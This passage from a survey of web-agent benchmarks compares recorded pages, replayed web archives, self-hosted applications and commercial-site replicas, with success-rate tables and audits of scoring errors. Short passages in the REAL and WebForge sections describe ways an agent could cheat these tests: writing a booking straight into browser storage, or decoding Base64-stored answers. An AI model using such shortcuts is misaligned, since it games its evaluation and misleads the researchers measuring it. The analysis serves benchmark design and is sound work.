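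The order of the agents also changed. FLAN-T5-XL led GPT-4 by three tasks on the recorded pages (four against one) but trailed it by about four on the live sites (eight against twelve). Either difference could easily be due to chance. The reversal could also be real, because FLAN-T5-XL had trained on *Mind2Web* demonstrations and may have learned which of several good actions the annotators tended to choose. That would help on the recordings but be of little use on a live site.

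The comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the pages, because the scoring changed along with the environment. On the recorded pages, a program counted a task as completed only if every action matched the recorded one. On the live sites, a person watched the agent and decided whether it had completed the task. The tasks also differed slightly, because Zheng and colleagues updated the dates in time-sensitive tasks and replaced tasks that website changes had invalidated.

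"GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded" attributes the gap between recorded and live results mainly to the many workable plans that a single reference route leaves out, and its figures support this. With human grounding, SeeAct matched the annotator at only about 63% of steps on the recorded pages, far too few to complete half of all seven-step tasks without error. Yet it completed 51% of tasks on the live sites, so many of the mismatches were probably harmless. Some would have been valid alternatives, and others may have been mistakes that the agent could correct on a live site.

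### Recorded conversations

In *Mind2Web*, the user describes the task once and says nothing more. Deng and colleagues suggested extending the dataset to conversations in which the user could add requirements or the agent could ask for confirmation. WebLINX, which Lù, Kasner and Reddy published in 2024, consists of recorded demonstrations in which people navigate real websites during a dialogue of several turns.

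A recorded dialogue restricts the agent even more than a recorded route, because the user's later messages are replies to what the human demonstrator did and said. If the agent asks a different but sensible question, the recording contains no reply to it, and the user's next message may answer a question the agent never asked.

Such demonstrations are also useful as training data, because training doesn't require the pages to respond. Gan and colleagues took 38,171 of their 213,517 training steps from WebLINX, about five times as many as from Mind2Web. However, a model that learns from a single demonstrated action at each step may learn to avoid good alternatives. Yang and colleagues try to limit this by reducing the penalty for a mismatch when few of the model's sampled actions match the demonstration.

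### Crediting more than one route

The simplest fix is to allow one wrong step per task, as in the middle column of the table above. This gave the largest gain to an agent that was weaker on live websites. FLAN-T5-XL rose from 4.4% to 24.4%, nearly three times its live success rate, while SeeAct with textual choices reached only 12.2%, a third of its live rate. A fixed allowance also treats a serious mistake the same as a harmless difference, and it is too small for a good agent that departs from the reference route at three points.

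A more precise method is to record several valid actions for each step. *OpenCUA* (2025) does this by hand for 100 tasks on desktop computers. In *MobiBench* (2025), Im, Jo and colleagues cover 508 tasks in 66 phone apps. They took existing recordings as the default routes and had two language models suggest other actions that would advance the task. People then removed bad suggestions and added missing actions, and three annotators voted on each step. Each step has 2.95 valid actions on average.

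During the test, any of these actions counts as correct. The agent then continues along the default route, and the program rewrites the agent's history to show the default action. This reduces the number of screens that must be stored. Im and colleagues needed 991 screens for the tasks in their comparison with working apps, and they estimate that storing every valid route would have taken about 6,533.

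In that comparison, they scored one agent, based on GPT-4.1, in four ways on a set of tasks from AndroidWorld, a test that runs working Android apps:

| Scoring method | All tasks | 16 tasks with the most crowded screens |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded screens, one route | 16.2% | 29.2% |
| Recorded screens, several actions per step | 34.0% | 47.9% |
| Working apps, state check | 30.6% | 14.6% |
| Working apps, human judges | 32.3% | 17.4% |

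When only one route counted as correct, the agent's measured success rate was half the rate human judges gave it. Allowing several actions per step brought the measured rate within two percentage points of the human one. Im and colleagues report this as 94.72% agreement with human evaluators, but they appear to have calculated that number from the two overall success rates, so it shows that the totals are close, not that the two methods agreed on individual tasks.

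Scores from the repaired test still call for caution. On the tasks with the most crowded screens (last column), the agent scored 47.9% on the repaired test but only 17.4% with human judges. There are only 16 such tasks, but Im and colleagues explain the gap convincingly. Annotators tend to record the shortest route. In a working app, an agent that takes a valid but longer route has to complete the rest of it, with more chances to go wrong, whereas the test returns it to the short one. The repaired test gives fair credit for alternative routes, but the agent still doesn't face the consequences of its choices, and the test cannot measure whether it can recover from a wrong screen.

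For *ElderBench* (2026), a test of phone agents for older users, annotators recorded several complete routes for the same task, and a program merged them into a graph with screens as nodes and actions as links. The agent succeeds if its actions lead to the final node and it then declares the task finished. It can switch from one recorded route to another, so its choices affect what it sees next. It still fails if it takes a good route that no annotator recorded.

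Other repairs deal with the history and the set of actions. *UI-S1* (2025) keeps the model's own earlier output in the history instead of substituting the annotator's, and reports that this score tracks success in live Android apps much more closely than a standard offline score does. Some recordings unfairly require an action, such as opening an app directly, that a model has no command for. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) leaves out these steps and reports only tasks in which at least 95% of the steps remain.

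All of these repairs except the one-error allowance come from tests on phones or desktop computers. Recording the alternatives would probably be harder for websites. Im and colleagues found that screens with more elements tend to offer more valid actions. Their phone screens average 37 elements, while a typical web page has hundreds or more.

### Tests of choosing the right element

Recorded pages are still a good way to test whether a model can find the right element on a crowded page. They are also cheap to make. Deng and colleagues paid workers $0.80 per accepted task, or about $1,900 for the whole dataset, not counting small extra payments and their own checking time. A test run needs no browser or website. No step depends on the agent's previous answer, so the steps can run in any order or all at once. The pages also stay the same from year to year, whereas a live task can expire when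 its site changes.

Fixed pages allow a kind of comparison that is nearly impossible on a working site. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bel*, studied how an agent should choose among several possible actions. At each step, a model proposed its preferred action and eight further samples, and different selection methods then chose from this same set. Their own method marks each proposed click on a copy of the screenshot and asks a second model how likely the click is to be right. On Multimodal-Mind2Web, with a small model called GUI-R1-3B making the proposals, the step success rates were:

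| Selection method | Step success rate |
|---|---|
| The model's preferred action | 38.0% |
| Majority vote | 42.5% |
| Another language model as judge | 46.0% |
| Bel | 50.8% |

Every method chose from the same proposals on the same pages, so the differences come from the selection alone. On a working site, two methods that disagreed at the first step could be on different pages after that. The result doesn't show how many tasks an agent with this method would complete, so Fan and colleagues ran separate tests in working Android apps and on MiniWoB++, and task success improved in both.

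Because each step has its own score, the recordings also help researchers find an agent's weaknesses. Gan and colleagues added small components to a web agent that let it pick an element or menu option directly instead of writing the action out as text. On websites absent from the training data, the step success rate rose from 45.8% to 46.0% for clicks, from 24.2% to 33.3% for typing, and from 14.8% to 39.8% for choosing from a menu, though the menu result covers only 72 steps. The overall rate rose by about three points, which doesn't show that nearly all the improvement was in typing and menus.

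The set-up still affects what such a score measures. Gan and colleagues cropped each page to a window of 1,280 by 1,000 pixels in which the correct element was always visible, so their agent never had to scroll to find it. They also gave the model at most 64 elements to choose from. Scores from this set-up are not comparable with scores from tests that use the full page.

Errors in the recordings also matter. Yang and colleagues corrected labels in Multimodal-Mind2Web and a similar phone dataset, and rewrote Multimodal-Mind2Web's symbolic action histories in ordinary language. On the corrected web version, GPT-5 with a separate grounding model averaged a step success rate of 47.0%, compared with 50.5% for their own 8-billion-parameter model. This is weak evidence that the small model is the better web agent, because its training data included Mind2Web demonstrations. It could have learned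 the annotators' habits from them, an opportunity GPT-5 may not have had.

Yang and colleagues also counted a step as correct if any of four attempts matched the recorded action. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger open model, from 48.0% to 57.6%, and GPT-5 from 47.0% to 50.3%. The extra matches are hard to interpret because the model's first answer was presumably wrong in some cases but may have been a good alternative to the recorded action in others.

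## Archives that replay real pages

An agent can't choose its own route through stored pages because clicking on them does nothing. On a working site, the page's scripts handle many clicks inside the browser, such as those that open a menu or turn a calendar to the next month. For other clicks, they send a request to the company's server and display its response. A researcher who saves the responses along with the scripts can later load the page offline, and the scripts will run again.

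Shi and colleagues used this idea for web agents in 2017, on the same platform as the miniature MiniWoB pages. Crowdworkers wrote questions and showed, with mouse and keyboard, how to answer them on real websites. The researchers stored the HTTP traffic from these visits (the requests and responses between browser and server) and used it to build an offline approximation of each site, so that the tasks would stay the same after the public site changed.

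### One click with a recorded response and one without

Most archives of this kind use one of two file formats, HAR (HTTP Archive) or WARC (Web Archive). *Web Execution Bundles* (Hantke, Snyder et al., 2025) describes them as nearly equivalent. Both store the headers and contents of every request and response, with metadata such as timestamps. One small difference is that WARC removes duplicates, while HAR keeps them. During replay, a program intercepts each browser request, looks for the same request in the archive and returns the recorded response.

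Suppose someone recorded a search for trucks in Columbus on 10 December. An agent opens the replayed page and clicks the date field. The calendar works without the server, so the agent can move to any month and choose any day. It chooses 10 December and clicks "Find Your Truck". The page's script sends a request containing the place and the date. The archive holds a response to that request, so the script displays the trucks and their prices.

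If the agent chooses 12 December instead, the calendar still works, but clicking "Find Your Truck" sends a request that is not in the archive. Nobody recorded which trucks were available that day, and the replay program has no database to look it up in, so the agent gets an error page or an empty list.

Even the recorded search for 10 December can fail on replay, because many sites add a timestamp, a random number or a session ID to their requests, so the same search looks different on each visit. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) describes software that records a visit, plays it back, and compares each request that finds no match with similar ones in the recording to see which parts have changed. The software then writes rules for that site that ignore those parts, and generates responses for requests that don't affect the task, such as visitor statistics. But a rule that mistakenly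 ignored the rental date along with the timestamp would return the trucks for 10 December to an agent that had searched for the 12th, and the agent might not notice.

### WARC-Bench and its subtasks

Srivastava, Li and colleagues (2025) used this technique to build a test called *WARC-Bench*. Its tasks, which they call subtasks, are self-contained, unambiguous goals that a person can reach in 1 to 20 actions, such as clicks, scrolls and typed entries. Examples are setting a departure and a return date, choosing a font from a menu, and showing only the support tickets marked "open". They argue that earlier tests left a gap between finding a single button and completing a long task across many pages.

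Short tasks also suit the technique. A subtask usually involves one or a few pages, so it needs few server responses, and one recording can cover most sensible ways of doing it. A recording would have to include thousands of searches to let an agent compare rental prices freely across places and dates.

Srivastava and colleagues listed 15 common types of subtask and chose 29 real websites they could record that had good examples of them, including GitHub, Zendesk and Google Earth. They wrote the tasks for these sites by hand. A language model generated 62 artificial sites and the tasks for them, and people checked those tasks. The benchmark has 438 tasks. The test set has 200, all on recorded sites, and the development set has 238, with 60 on recorded sites and 178 on artificial ones. Another 1,059 tasks on artificial sites are for training. Each run gets its own copy of the recording, so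 one agent's actions can't affect the next run, and nothing reaches the actual website.

A program checks each result in one of four ways:

- A **JavaScript check** inspects the page itself, for example to see whether a slider has the value 4.
- A **URL match** compares the address of the agent's final page with the expected one.
- A **string match** compares the agent's answer with a stored text.
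- A **JSON match** does the same for an answer with named fields, such as a total towing fee of 657.

All four score only the outcome. An agent that fills in the return date first and the departure date second gets full credit, which it would not get on *Mind2Web*'s recorded pages. But this method requires every task to have a single correct end state, which rules out open-ended goals and makes some instructions rather fussy. In one task, the agent must leave a filter menu open afterwards "for the user to verify your selection".

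### Results on recorded and artificial sites

The table gives success rates for some of the models, which date from 2024 and 2025. Except in the second row, the models ran in Srivastava and colleagues' simple harness, which supplies screenshots and accepts eight types of action.

| Model | Artificial sites (178 tasks) | Recorded sites, development set (60 tasks) | Recorded sites, test set (200 tasks) |
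|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.3% | 81.7% | 64.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's own computer-use harness | 79.9% | 76.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5 | 72.7% | 61.7% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 64.2% | 51.7% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B after subtask training | 87.6% | 76.7% | 52.3% |

The harness again has a large effect on scores. Claude Sonnet 4 scored almost 18 points lower on the test set when it ran in Anthropic's own harness, a drop larger than the gap between it and GPT-5.

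Srivastava and colleagues conclude that tests need real sites because agents do worse on them than on artificial ones, but the table only partly supports this. Claude Sonnet 4 scored less than three points lower on the development set, which uses recorded sites, than on the artificial sites. It scored another 17 points lower on the test set, which also uses recorded sites. For this model, the choice of tasks made a much larger difference than whether the pages were real. The retrained Qwen model, which had practised on artificial sites from the same kind of generator, beat Claude Sonnet 4 on the artificial sites but trailed it by more than 12 points on the test set.

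Three people who had not helped build the benchmark completed about 87% of the 60 recorded tasks in the development set. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 81.7% of the same tasks, about three fewer. Its 64.8% on the test set is not comparable with the human score, because it comes from different tasks. The people failed mostly on tasks that involved reading long texts or giving an answer in a set format. Few failures seem to have been caused by pages missing from the recording, which is encouraging for the method.

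### Do subtasks predict longer tasks?

The case for testing subtasks depends partly on whether the results predict performance on longer tasks. Srivastava and colleagues ran six models in the same harness on WARC-Bench and on the self-hosted sites of *WebArena*, except its map site. Both tests ranked the models in the same order, except that GPT-5 and the retrained 72B model, which were one point apart on WARC-Bench, swapped places. A test of locating single elements gave a very different order, with GPT-5 last.

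Their claim that MiniWoB++ is a poor guide to longer tasks seems too strong. Its ranking matched *WebArena*'s except that GPT-5 fell from second to fourth. The comparison covers six models, two of them retrained versions of two others, so it is thin evidence that recorded pages predict performance on long tasks better than miniature ones do.

Another of their experiments separates planning from execution. One model broke a long task into subtasks and another carried them out, on 165 *WebArena* tasks:

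| Planner | Executor | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Retrained Qwen | 24.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 31.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Retrained Qwen | 35.8% |

Replacing the executor with the retrained model, which had scored 15 points higher on WARC-Bench, added two to four points, while replacing the planner added nine to eleven. Skill at subtasks helps, but in this experiment most of the difference between a weak and a strong agent came from planning, which tasks within a page hardly test.

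### How faithfully do archives replay?

Hantke and colleagues measured how much a page's behaviour changes on replay. In web security and privacy, their field, researchers often replay archived pages to study what the scripts do. Their crawler tried to visit about 10,000 of the most popular websites and completed 8,479 visits. Two programs recorded each visit, so the HAR and WARC files held the same traffic. During the original visit, the crawler also counted how often each page called two groups of browser functions, one for reading and changing the styles of page elements and one for passing messages between parts of a page.

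Hantke and colleagues then replayed the files and counted again. Some replays failed outright, which left 8,150 sites and 42,179 counts to compare, each for one function on one site. The replay count matched the original in 54% of cases for both HAR and WARC. It was lower in about 42% of cases.

The paper's own format, .web, matched in 93% of cases. It includes a log of what the browser did during the original visit, and the 93% comes from reading that log rather than from better replay. The log is very useful for finding out what a page did in 2025, but it doesn't help an agent that wants to click on something new, because it covers only what happened during that visit.

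The 54% figure also doesn't measure how many pages replay correctly, because a page that called a function 412 times originally and 411 times on replay counts as a mismatch, though it may look identical. Averaged over sites, the difference from the original was 13% to 14%, and advertising was one cause. In an example from the paper, a Google advertisement on the live page loaded new content after a few seconds, which led to many style calls, while the archived version displayed only a static logo. The missing content would weaken a test of how agents cope with advertisements, but it wouldn't hinder an agent looking for a truck.

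Other causes are more serious for agents. Sites that use Cloudflare's bot protection tended to make fewer calls on replay, probably because the page could no longer communicate with Cloudflare's servers. Srivastava and colleagues report that such sites often can't be archived at all, so a benchmark of replayed pages tends to leave out the sites that are hardest for automated visitors.

A second count by Hantke and colleagues is somewhat closer to what an agent needs. It covers inline event handlers, which are code attached to page elements that runs on events such as clicks. Scripts added such handlers on 1,644 sites in the original visits, but on only 1,472 in replays from WARC and 1,368 in replays from HAR. By this measure, replay lost 10% to 17% of the sites, much less than one might infer from the 54%.

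Neither count shows whether the text is right, or what happens after a click, because the crawler only loaded the pages. *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) treats likeness to the original and working controls as separate properties. Its automatically rebuilt copies of five sites looked more like the originals than the *WebHarbor* replicas did, but passed 63% of interaction tests, compared with 77% for *WebHarbor*. These sites were rebuilt rather than replayed, but a replayed page can also look right and then fail when the agent presses a button whose response is missing from the archive.

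A replayed page can also behave differently as time passes, because it runs in a current browser and its scripts read the computer's clock. Hantke and colleagues give the example of insecure scripts on secure pages, which Chromium has blocked since 2015, so an old page may lose functions that once worked. If a calendar opens at the current month, "select 6 June 2024" becomes a longer task every month unless the replay software sets the clock back.

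### The Wayback Machine as a test site

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine is a public collection of old web pages. What it displays under a given date may never have existed, which is a problem for using it as a ready-made test environment. *Right HTML, Wrong JSON* (Weigle, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) traces this problem on the front page of CNN's website.

In April 2015, CNN began to load most of its front page with a script that requested the stories as separate files. The Internet Archive's standard crawler downloads pages without running their scripts, so it often did not save those files when it saved the page. When a file is missing, the Wayback Machine substitutes the copy closest in date. Between April 2015 and July 2016, almost 15,000 archived copies of the front page showed stories saved more than two days before or after the page itself, and the largest gap was 90 days. In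 a sample of 600 copies spanning about ten months, 45 displayed the same main headline.

These errors are hard to notice, because the stories fit the layout and the page doesn't display its date prominently. An agent asked for the day's top story could read the page correctly and still give the wrong answer for that date. Whether a scorer marked it right would depend on where the reference answer came from. Crawlers that run a full browser largely avoid the problem by saving the page and its stories together. They are much slower, but still practical for a benchmark with a few dozen sites. The Internet Archive still used the faster method for most of its crawling when Weigle and colleagues wrote.

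The Wayback Machine also can't serve a page that nobody saved. It is a shared public service, and a test of 300 tasks with 20 page loads each would load 6,000 pages from it for every model, with many separate requests per page. Archived pages can still help in building a test. In *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) used snapshots from the Internet Archive as patterns for their own working sites.

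### How much freedom replay gives back

Within a page, replay gives an agent nearly the freedom it has on the live site. It can fill in a form in any order, open the wrong menu and close it again, or correct a mistyped phone number. This covers a good part of ordinary browsing, since most consecutive actions in the *Mind2Web* recordings took place on a single page. Some of those actions would still need a response from the server, however. Mistakes also affect what the agent sees next, so an agent that searches for a car instead of a truck no longer gets the truck page anyway.

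The agent can move only among pages that the recording contains, but this is still better than a fixed sequence. An agent that took the shortcut described by Zheng and colleagues could reach the target page in a replayed archive if the shortcut and the annotator's link had the same address, because the annotator's visit had saved that page. An equally good page that the annotator hadn't visited, such as another section of the site with the same information, would produce an error. A failure on a replayed site can therefore be the agent's fault or the result of a gap in the recording, and the success rate alone doesn't distinguish between them.

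Kar and colleagues had an agent browse each site while their software recorded it. They dealt with such gaps by keeping a recording only if an agent could complete the task on the replayed pages. This left 15,600 recordings, far more than anyone has built by hand. Every task has at least one route that works, but other routes may fail, and the method favours tasks that an existing model could already do. Kar and colleagues call the recordings a "narrow and partial view" of live websites.

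Their purpose was training, and the results give some idea of what agents learn from replayed pages. They trained one version of an 8-billion-parameter model on recordings and another on artificial sites written by a coding agent, and tested both on live websites:

| Live test | Before training | Trained on recordings | Trained on artificial sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 28.6% | 35.3% | 39.2% |
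| WebTailBench | 21.8% | 30.2% | 33.5% |
| DeepShop | 24.1% | 35.8% | 34.2% |

Practice on recordings seems to carry over to live sites, although part of the gain probably comes from an earlier stage in which the model imitated successful runs. More surprisingly, artificial pages did better on two of the three tests. One reason may be that they respond to whatever the agent tries, so it can learn from more of its attempts. But Kar and colleagues also designed these pages around skills they identified from an agent's attempts at Online-Mind2Web tasks, which would give the pages an advantage on that test. The difference on DeepShop is within the variation between runs.

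Replay is weakest where an action should change something on the server. If the recorded visitor reserved a truck for two days, the archive may hold a page confirming a two-day reservation. An agent that reserves the truck for three days will get an error or, if requests are matched loosely, the wrong confirmation. The list of reservations will also stay the same unless the recording includes the right version of it. Kar and colleagues built their artificial sites partly because such tasks are difficult to extract from recorded traffic. *MintAct* (2026) adopted both kinds of environment from *Weblica*, but took all 10,000 of its web tasks for reinforcement learning from the artificial sites.

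## Self-hosted applications and copies of commercial sites

Unlike a replayed archive, a self-hosted site can handle a reservation that nobody recorded in advance, because it runs the software that stores reservations.

### From a known state to a reset

The best-known test of this kind, *WebArena*, runs its sites in containers. A container packages a program with its files and data so that researchers can restart it from a saved copy. One run has four stages:

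1. The researchers start every site from its saved copy and log the agent in. The shop then has the same orders, and the forum the same posts, as in every other run.
2. The agent receives an instruction and acts until it gives a final answer or reaches the step limit. It can take any route the software supports, and it has to live with its mistakes.
3. A program checks the answer, the final page or the stored data.
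4. The researchers restore the saved copy.

If researchers don't reset a site after an agent uses it, that agent's changes can spoil the next agent's task. For example, if one agent cancels a pending order, a later agent that counts the pending orders correctly will be marked wrong. Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reset the sites before their evaluations in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, but still flagged at least one task in which changes from the preceding run may have carried over.

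### WebArena and WorkArena

Zhou and colleagues built *WebArena* largely from software that real organisations use. Its 812 tasks take place on an online shop, its administration pages, a forum modelled on Reddit, the code-hosting platform GitLab, a map and a copy of Wikipedia. In 2023, GPT-4 completed 14.41% of the tasks and people completed 78.24%.

*Surfer 2* (2025), which presents an agent for browsers and other software, lists three kinds of check for these tasks: the address of the agent's final page, a required item in that page's DOM, and a model's verdict on the answer. For the verdict, it uses a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges. The address and DOM checks allow any route but depend on the page where the agent stops, so an agent that completes its task and then returns to the home page can fail an address check.

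The most recent scores come from smaller or newer versions of *WebArena*. Gan and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 tasks, and it scored at most 30.9% under the official rules. This probably reflects the harness more than the model, since changing the harness nearly tripled GPT-5.5's score on the *WebHarbor* replicas. Srivastava and colleagues had also reached 35.8% on 165 *WebArena* tasks, presumably the same ones, with the older Claude Sonnet 4 as planner. In the best GPT-5.5 set-up, 32 of the 102 failures began with the agent scrolling up and down without finding anything new, and nine with a command the harness could not execute.

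*WebArena-Pro* (2026) introduces 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications. Some tasks require the agent to extract information from audio or video. The best agent, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 37.0% of the tasks within 50 steps. No open model exceeded 27.7%.

WorkArena tests agents on office work in ServiceNow, a commercial platform that companies use for jobs such as handling support requests. It has 33 tasks, and its extension WorkArena++ has 682 longer ones. According to Yuan and colleagues, some tasks in the extension give the agent the steps, while others give it a ticket and require it to look up the procedure in a knowledge base. The WorkArena-L2 tasks, on which GPT-5 scored 69.4% in August 2025, belong to this extension. ServiceNow is a product in daily use, but all the tasks share one company's interface, so a high score is weak evidence of how an agent would do on other websites.

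### Correct runs that fail the check

A state check always returns the same verdict for the same result. This makes scores repeatable, but a faulty rule will cause the same error in every run.

The largest known discrepancy is in AgentRewardBench (2025), a collection of agent runs that experts labelled for success, side effects and repetitive loops. Gan and colleagues cite it as evidence that rule-based checks can miss successful runs. On a sample of *WebArena* tasks, Claude 3.7's success rate was 55.1% according to the experts but 30.8% under the official rules, so the rules must have failed at least 44% of the runs that the experts counted as successful.

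A more recent audit found a smaller gap. Gan and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on all 165 WebArena-Lite tasks in four set-ups and reviewed every run that the official rules had failed. They changed a failure to a success only if the recorded pages, actions or final answer showed that the agent had met the task's requirements. In all four set-ups the model updated a written memory after each action, and in two the agent also received a guide to the usual procedure for the task.

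| Step limit and guide | Official rules | After human review |
|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 49 tasks (29.7%) | 58 tasks (35.2%) |
| 15 steps, with guide | 49 tasks (29.7%) | 61 tasks (37.0%) |
| 25 steps | 43 tasks (26.1%) | 57 tasks (34.5%) |
| 25 steps, with guide | 51 tasks (30.9%) | 63 tasks (38.2%) |

Common causes were a correct answer in the wrong format, a change to the site that the rule did not detect, and a correct result followed by an invalid command to stop. In one task, the agent had to find the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport. It found the answer, about three hours and 24 minutes, by the fourth step, but then produced several badly formatted final commands, and the run ended in an execution error.

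These errors also distort comparisons between set-ups. Under the official rules, the agent without the guide oddly appears to complete six fewer tasks when the limit rises from 15 to 25 steps. After review, it completes only one fewer. At 15 steps, the guide seems to make no difference under the official rules but adds three tasks after review. None of these differences is large enough to rule out chance. Each task ran only once per set-up, and 34 tasks changed outcome between the two 25-step set-ups, 20 in favour of the guide and 14 against it.

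The audit can only raise scores, because the reviewers did not look at runs that had passed, some of which were probably wrong. ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* reports that the language model in *WebArena*'s scoring makes mistakes on sums as simple as 45 + 8, for which it apparently marked 63 as correct. It also reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test that includes airline customer service. A check of the final state can make this error whenever the right outcome is to leave the data unchanged.

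Final-state checks also do not cover how the agent reached that state. ST-WebAgentBench adds safety rules to *WebArena* tasks, and Yuan and colleagues report that the success rate on this benchmark drops from 24.3% to 15.0% when the agent must also obey the rules.

The evidence suggests that *WebArena*'s official scores are usually too low. They were too low by 24 points in one study and by between five and eight in the other. The studies used different agents and standards of review, so nobody can correct an old score by adding a constant.

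### Repairing WebArena

*WebArena Verified* keeps WebArena's sites but repairs its tasks and scoring. It audits all 812 tasks, clarifies ambiguous instructions and corrects checks that did not match the tasks. The old scoring often looked for a piece of text in the agent's answer. The new scoring requires an answer in a fixed structure with a status code, and it compares dates, numbers and other values according to their type, so an agent no longer fails because it wrote a date in a different format.

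For one baseline agent, the revision reduced false negatives (successful runs marked as failures) by about 11%. If this means 11% of the false negatives, most of them remain. A reduction of 11 percentage points would be larger than the whole gap that Gan and colleagues found.

The current release scores runs from the agent's answers and recorded network traffic, as ServiceNow's *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark* explains. Researchers can therefore rescore a run without starting the sites, for example after someone finds a faulty scoring rule. The guide in ServiceNow's *WebArena Verified* demonstrates this with the saved log of an agent asked to count a shop's successful orders for each month from January to May 2023.

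Traffic-based scoring limits how an agent can complete some tasks. The check requires one specific request from the browser, so an agent that gets the same result by other means fails. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) had this problem with an agent that can call a site's programming interface directly instead of clicking through its pages. The study kept the revised instructions but used *WebArena*'s older outcome checks for the tasks in its main comparison. Whether the stricter check is a fault depends on the purpose of the test. If the test is meant to show whether an agent can operate web pages, there is good reason to exclude an agent that bypasses them.

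Other researchers have adopted the revision. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) chose it as more reliable and reproducible than the original. But a self-hosted test can still lose tasks over time. *Web$hell* (2026) left out 23 of the 812 tasks because the copy of Wikipedia they needed could no longer be downloaded. The developers first described the smaller "Hard" version as a subset of 137 tasks that cuts the cost of a test by 83%, but ServiceNow's current release has 258 tasks. Two "WebArena Verified Hard" scores may therefore refer to different sets of tasks.

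### REAL and its eleven replicas

*WebArena*'s shop works, but it doesn't look or behave like Amazon. For *REAL*, Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues (2025) built replicas of 11 commercial sites, including Omnizon (Amazon), Staynb (Airbnb), GoMail (Gmail) and UDriver (Uber). They criticise *WebArena* because some tasks are vague or artificial, it allows shortcuts that real sites don't offer, and it takes work to install. Their replicas are hosted publicly, so anyone can send an agent to them.

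Prices, messages, availability, the date and the time are all fixed. Each site keeps its changeable data in localStorage, which is storage inside the visitor's browser, instead of in a shared database. Each agent therefore has its own copy of the site's state, and two agents can book the same room without affecting each other. To run a task, the harness opens a configuration page that sets up the site. When the agent finishes, it goes to an address ending in "/submit", which captures the stored data and the agent's answer. An address ending in "/clear" resets the site.

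One of the 112 tasks illustrates their difficulty. The agent has to find the place in London where the user last stayed, book it again for 12 to 14 December if its rating is high enough, and send the landlord a message that mentions the earlier visit.

For tasks that change something, a program compares the stored data before and after the run and checks the differences against a list of expected values. Every value on the list must match exactly. A harmful change that the list doesn't cover could pass unnoticed, so *WebHarbor*'s comparison of the whole database is safer. Garg and colleagues also let agents run their own JavaScript on the page. Because the data are in the browser, an agent could in principle write a finished booking directly into storage without using the site. Garg and colleagues verify entries for the public leaderboard by hand, which should catch crude cases.

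For questions, a language model compares the agent's answer with a task-specific list of criteria. Some tasks need both checks, such as buying an item and reporting the final price. Others are deliberately impossible, and the agent should report why, for example that the requested flight doesn't exist or that the payment details are invalid.

In the launch results of April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning completed 46 of the 112 tasks (41.07%). Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 43, o3 completed 39 and GPT-4o completed 16. With so few tasks, the margin of error on the top score is about nine percentage points either way, so the order of the first three is uncertain. Surprisingly, OpenAI's model built for operating computers completed only eight. Garg and colleagues examined its runs by hand and found that irrelevant details often distracted it and that it didn't complete the final steps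 of several tasks.

Recorded pages can't reveal many of the failures. One agent was supposed to buy two items but clicked the wrong button for the second, so only the first went into the basket. It then checked out as if both were there. In UDriver, agents opened a menu to schedule a ride for later and could not get back to the booking.

The replicas also raise a legal question, because they imitate the design of commercial products. Garg and colleagues say that they have no connection with the companies and that they designed the sites as transformative research tools under the principles of fair use, an exception in US copyright law. This is the developers' position, not a court ruling. In a public registry of agent tests, the entry for AI Alliance's *WebArena Verified*, the revised *WebArena*, has a legal notice that classes the test as a clone of live websites.

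### WebForge and its generated sites

Building a replica takes skilled work, which limits how many sites a test can include. Yuan and colleagues gave all of this work to AI systems. Their pipeline has four stages, and one of the tasks, booking a wedding venue, shows how they fit together:

1. A planning agent designs the task. Gemini 3 Pro drafted a request for a date in May 2026 when the venue is affordable and its white roses are in full bloom. Claude Opus 4.5 revised the draft, adding a 10% service fee and a preference for Saturdays that left 16 May as the only right date.
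2. A generation agent builds the site. It studied three real venue websites for their layout and tone, then wrote eight pages, with the prices and flowering times in two charts.
3. A refinement agent repairs the site and adds disturbances. It created ten more pages so that every link led somewhere. It also added a cookie banner and a pop-up offer of a private tour, which appears after a random delay of 5 to 15 seconds. On other sites it simulates slow connections.
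4. A validation agent carries out the planned solution in a browser, with a limit of 50 steps. Here it needed 24.

The finished sites consist of static files and need no server. As in *REAL*, the browser stores whatever the agent changes. The state check is built into the site. After a booking, a script computes a confirmation code from what the agent did. A wrong menu or guest count produces a different code that looks as valid as the correct one. The agent reports its code and the total price, $11,440, and a language model compares them with the correct values. The researchers can also tell from the code what kind of mistake the agent made.

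The protection against cheating is weaker than the paper suggests. The site stores the correct answers in a data file, encoded in Base64. Yuan and colleagues call the answers encrypted, but Base64 is only a different way of writing text and needs no key to reverse. An agent that could open the file and run a line of code would have the answer without visiting the booking form.

The pipeline generated 1,260 tasks in seven areas, from shopping to content moderation, and 934 of them passed validation. The planner sets the difficulty in advance on seven scales, such as the number of pages to visit, the amount of arithmetic and the need to read images. A Level 1 task can be moderately hard on at most two scales. A Level 3 task must be very hard on at least two and moderately hard on at least two more. The table gives success rates for some of the models, which were current in early 2026.

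| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All 934 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.4% | 82.1% | 58.0% | 75.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.7% | 74.7% | 48.1% | 69.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 84.4% | 73.8% | 39.2% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.9% | 31.1% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 61.8% | 25.9% | 6.1% | 31.3% |

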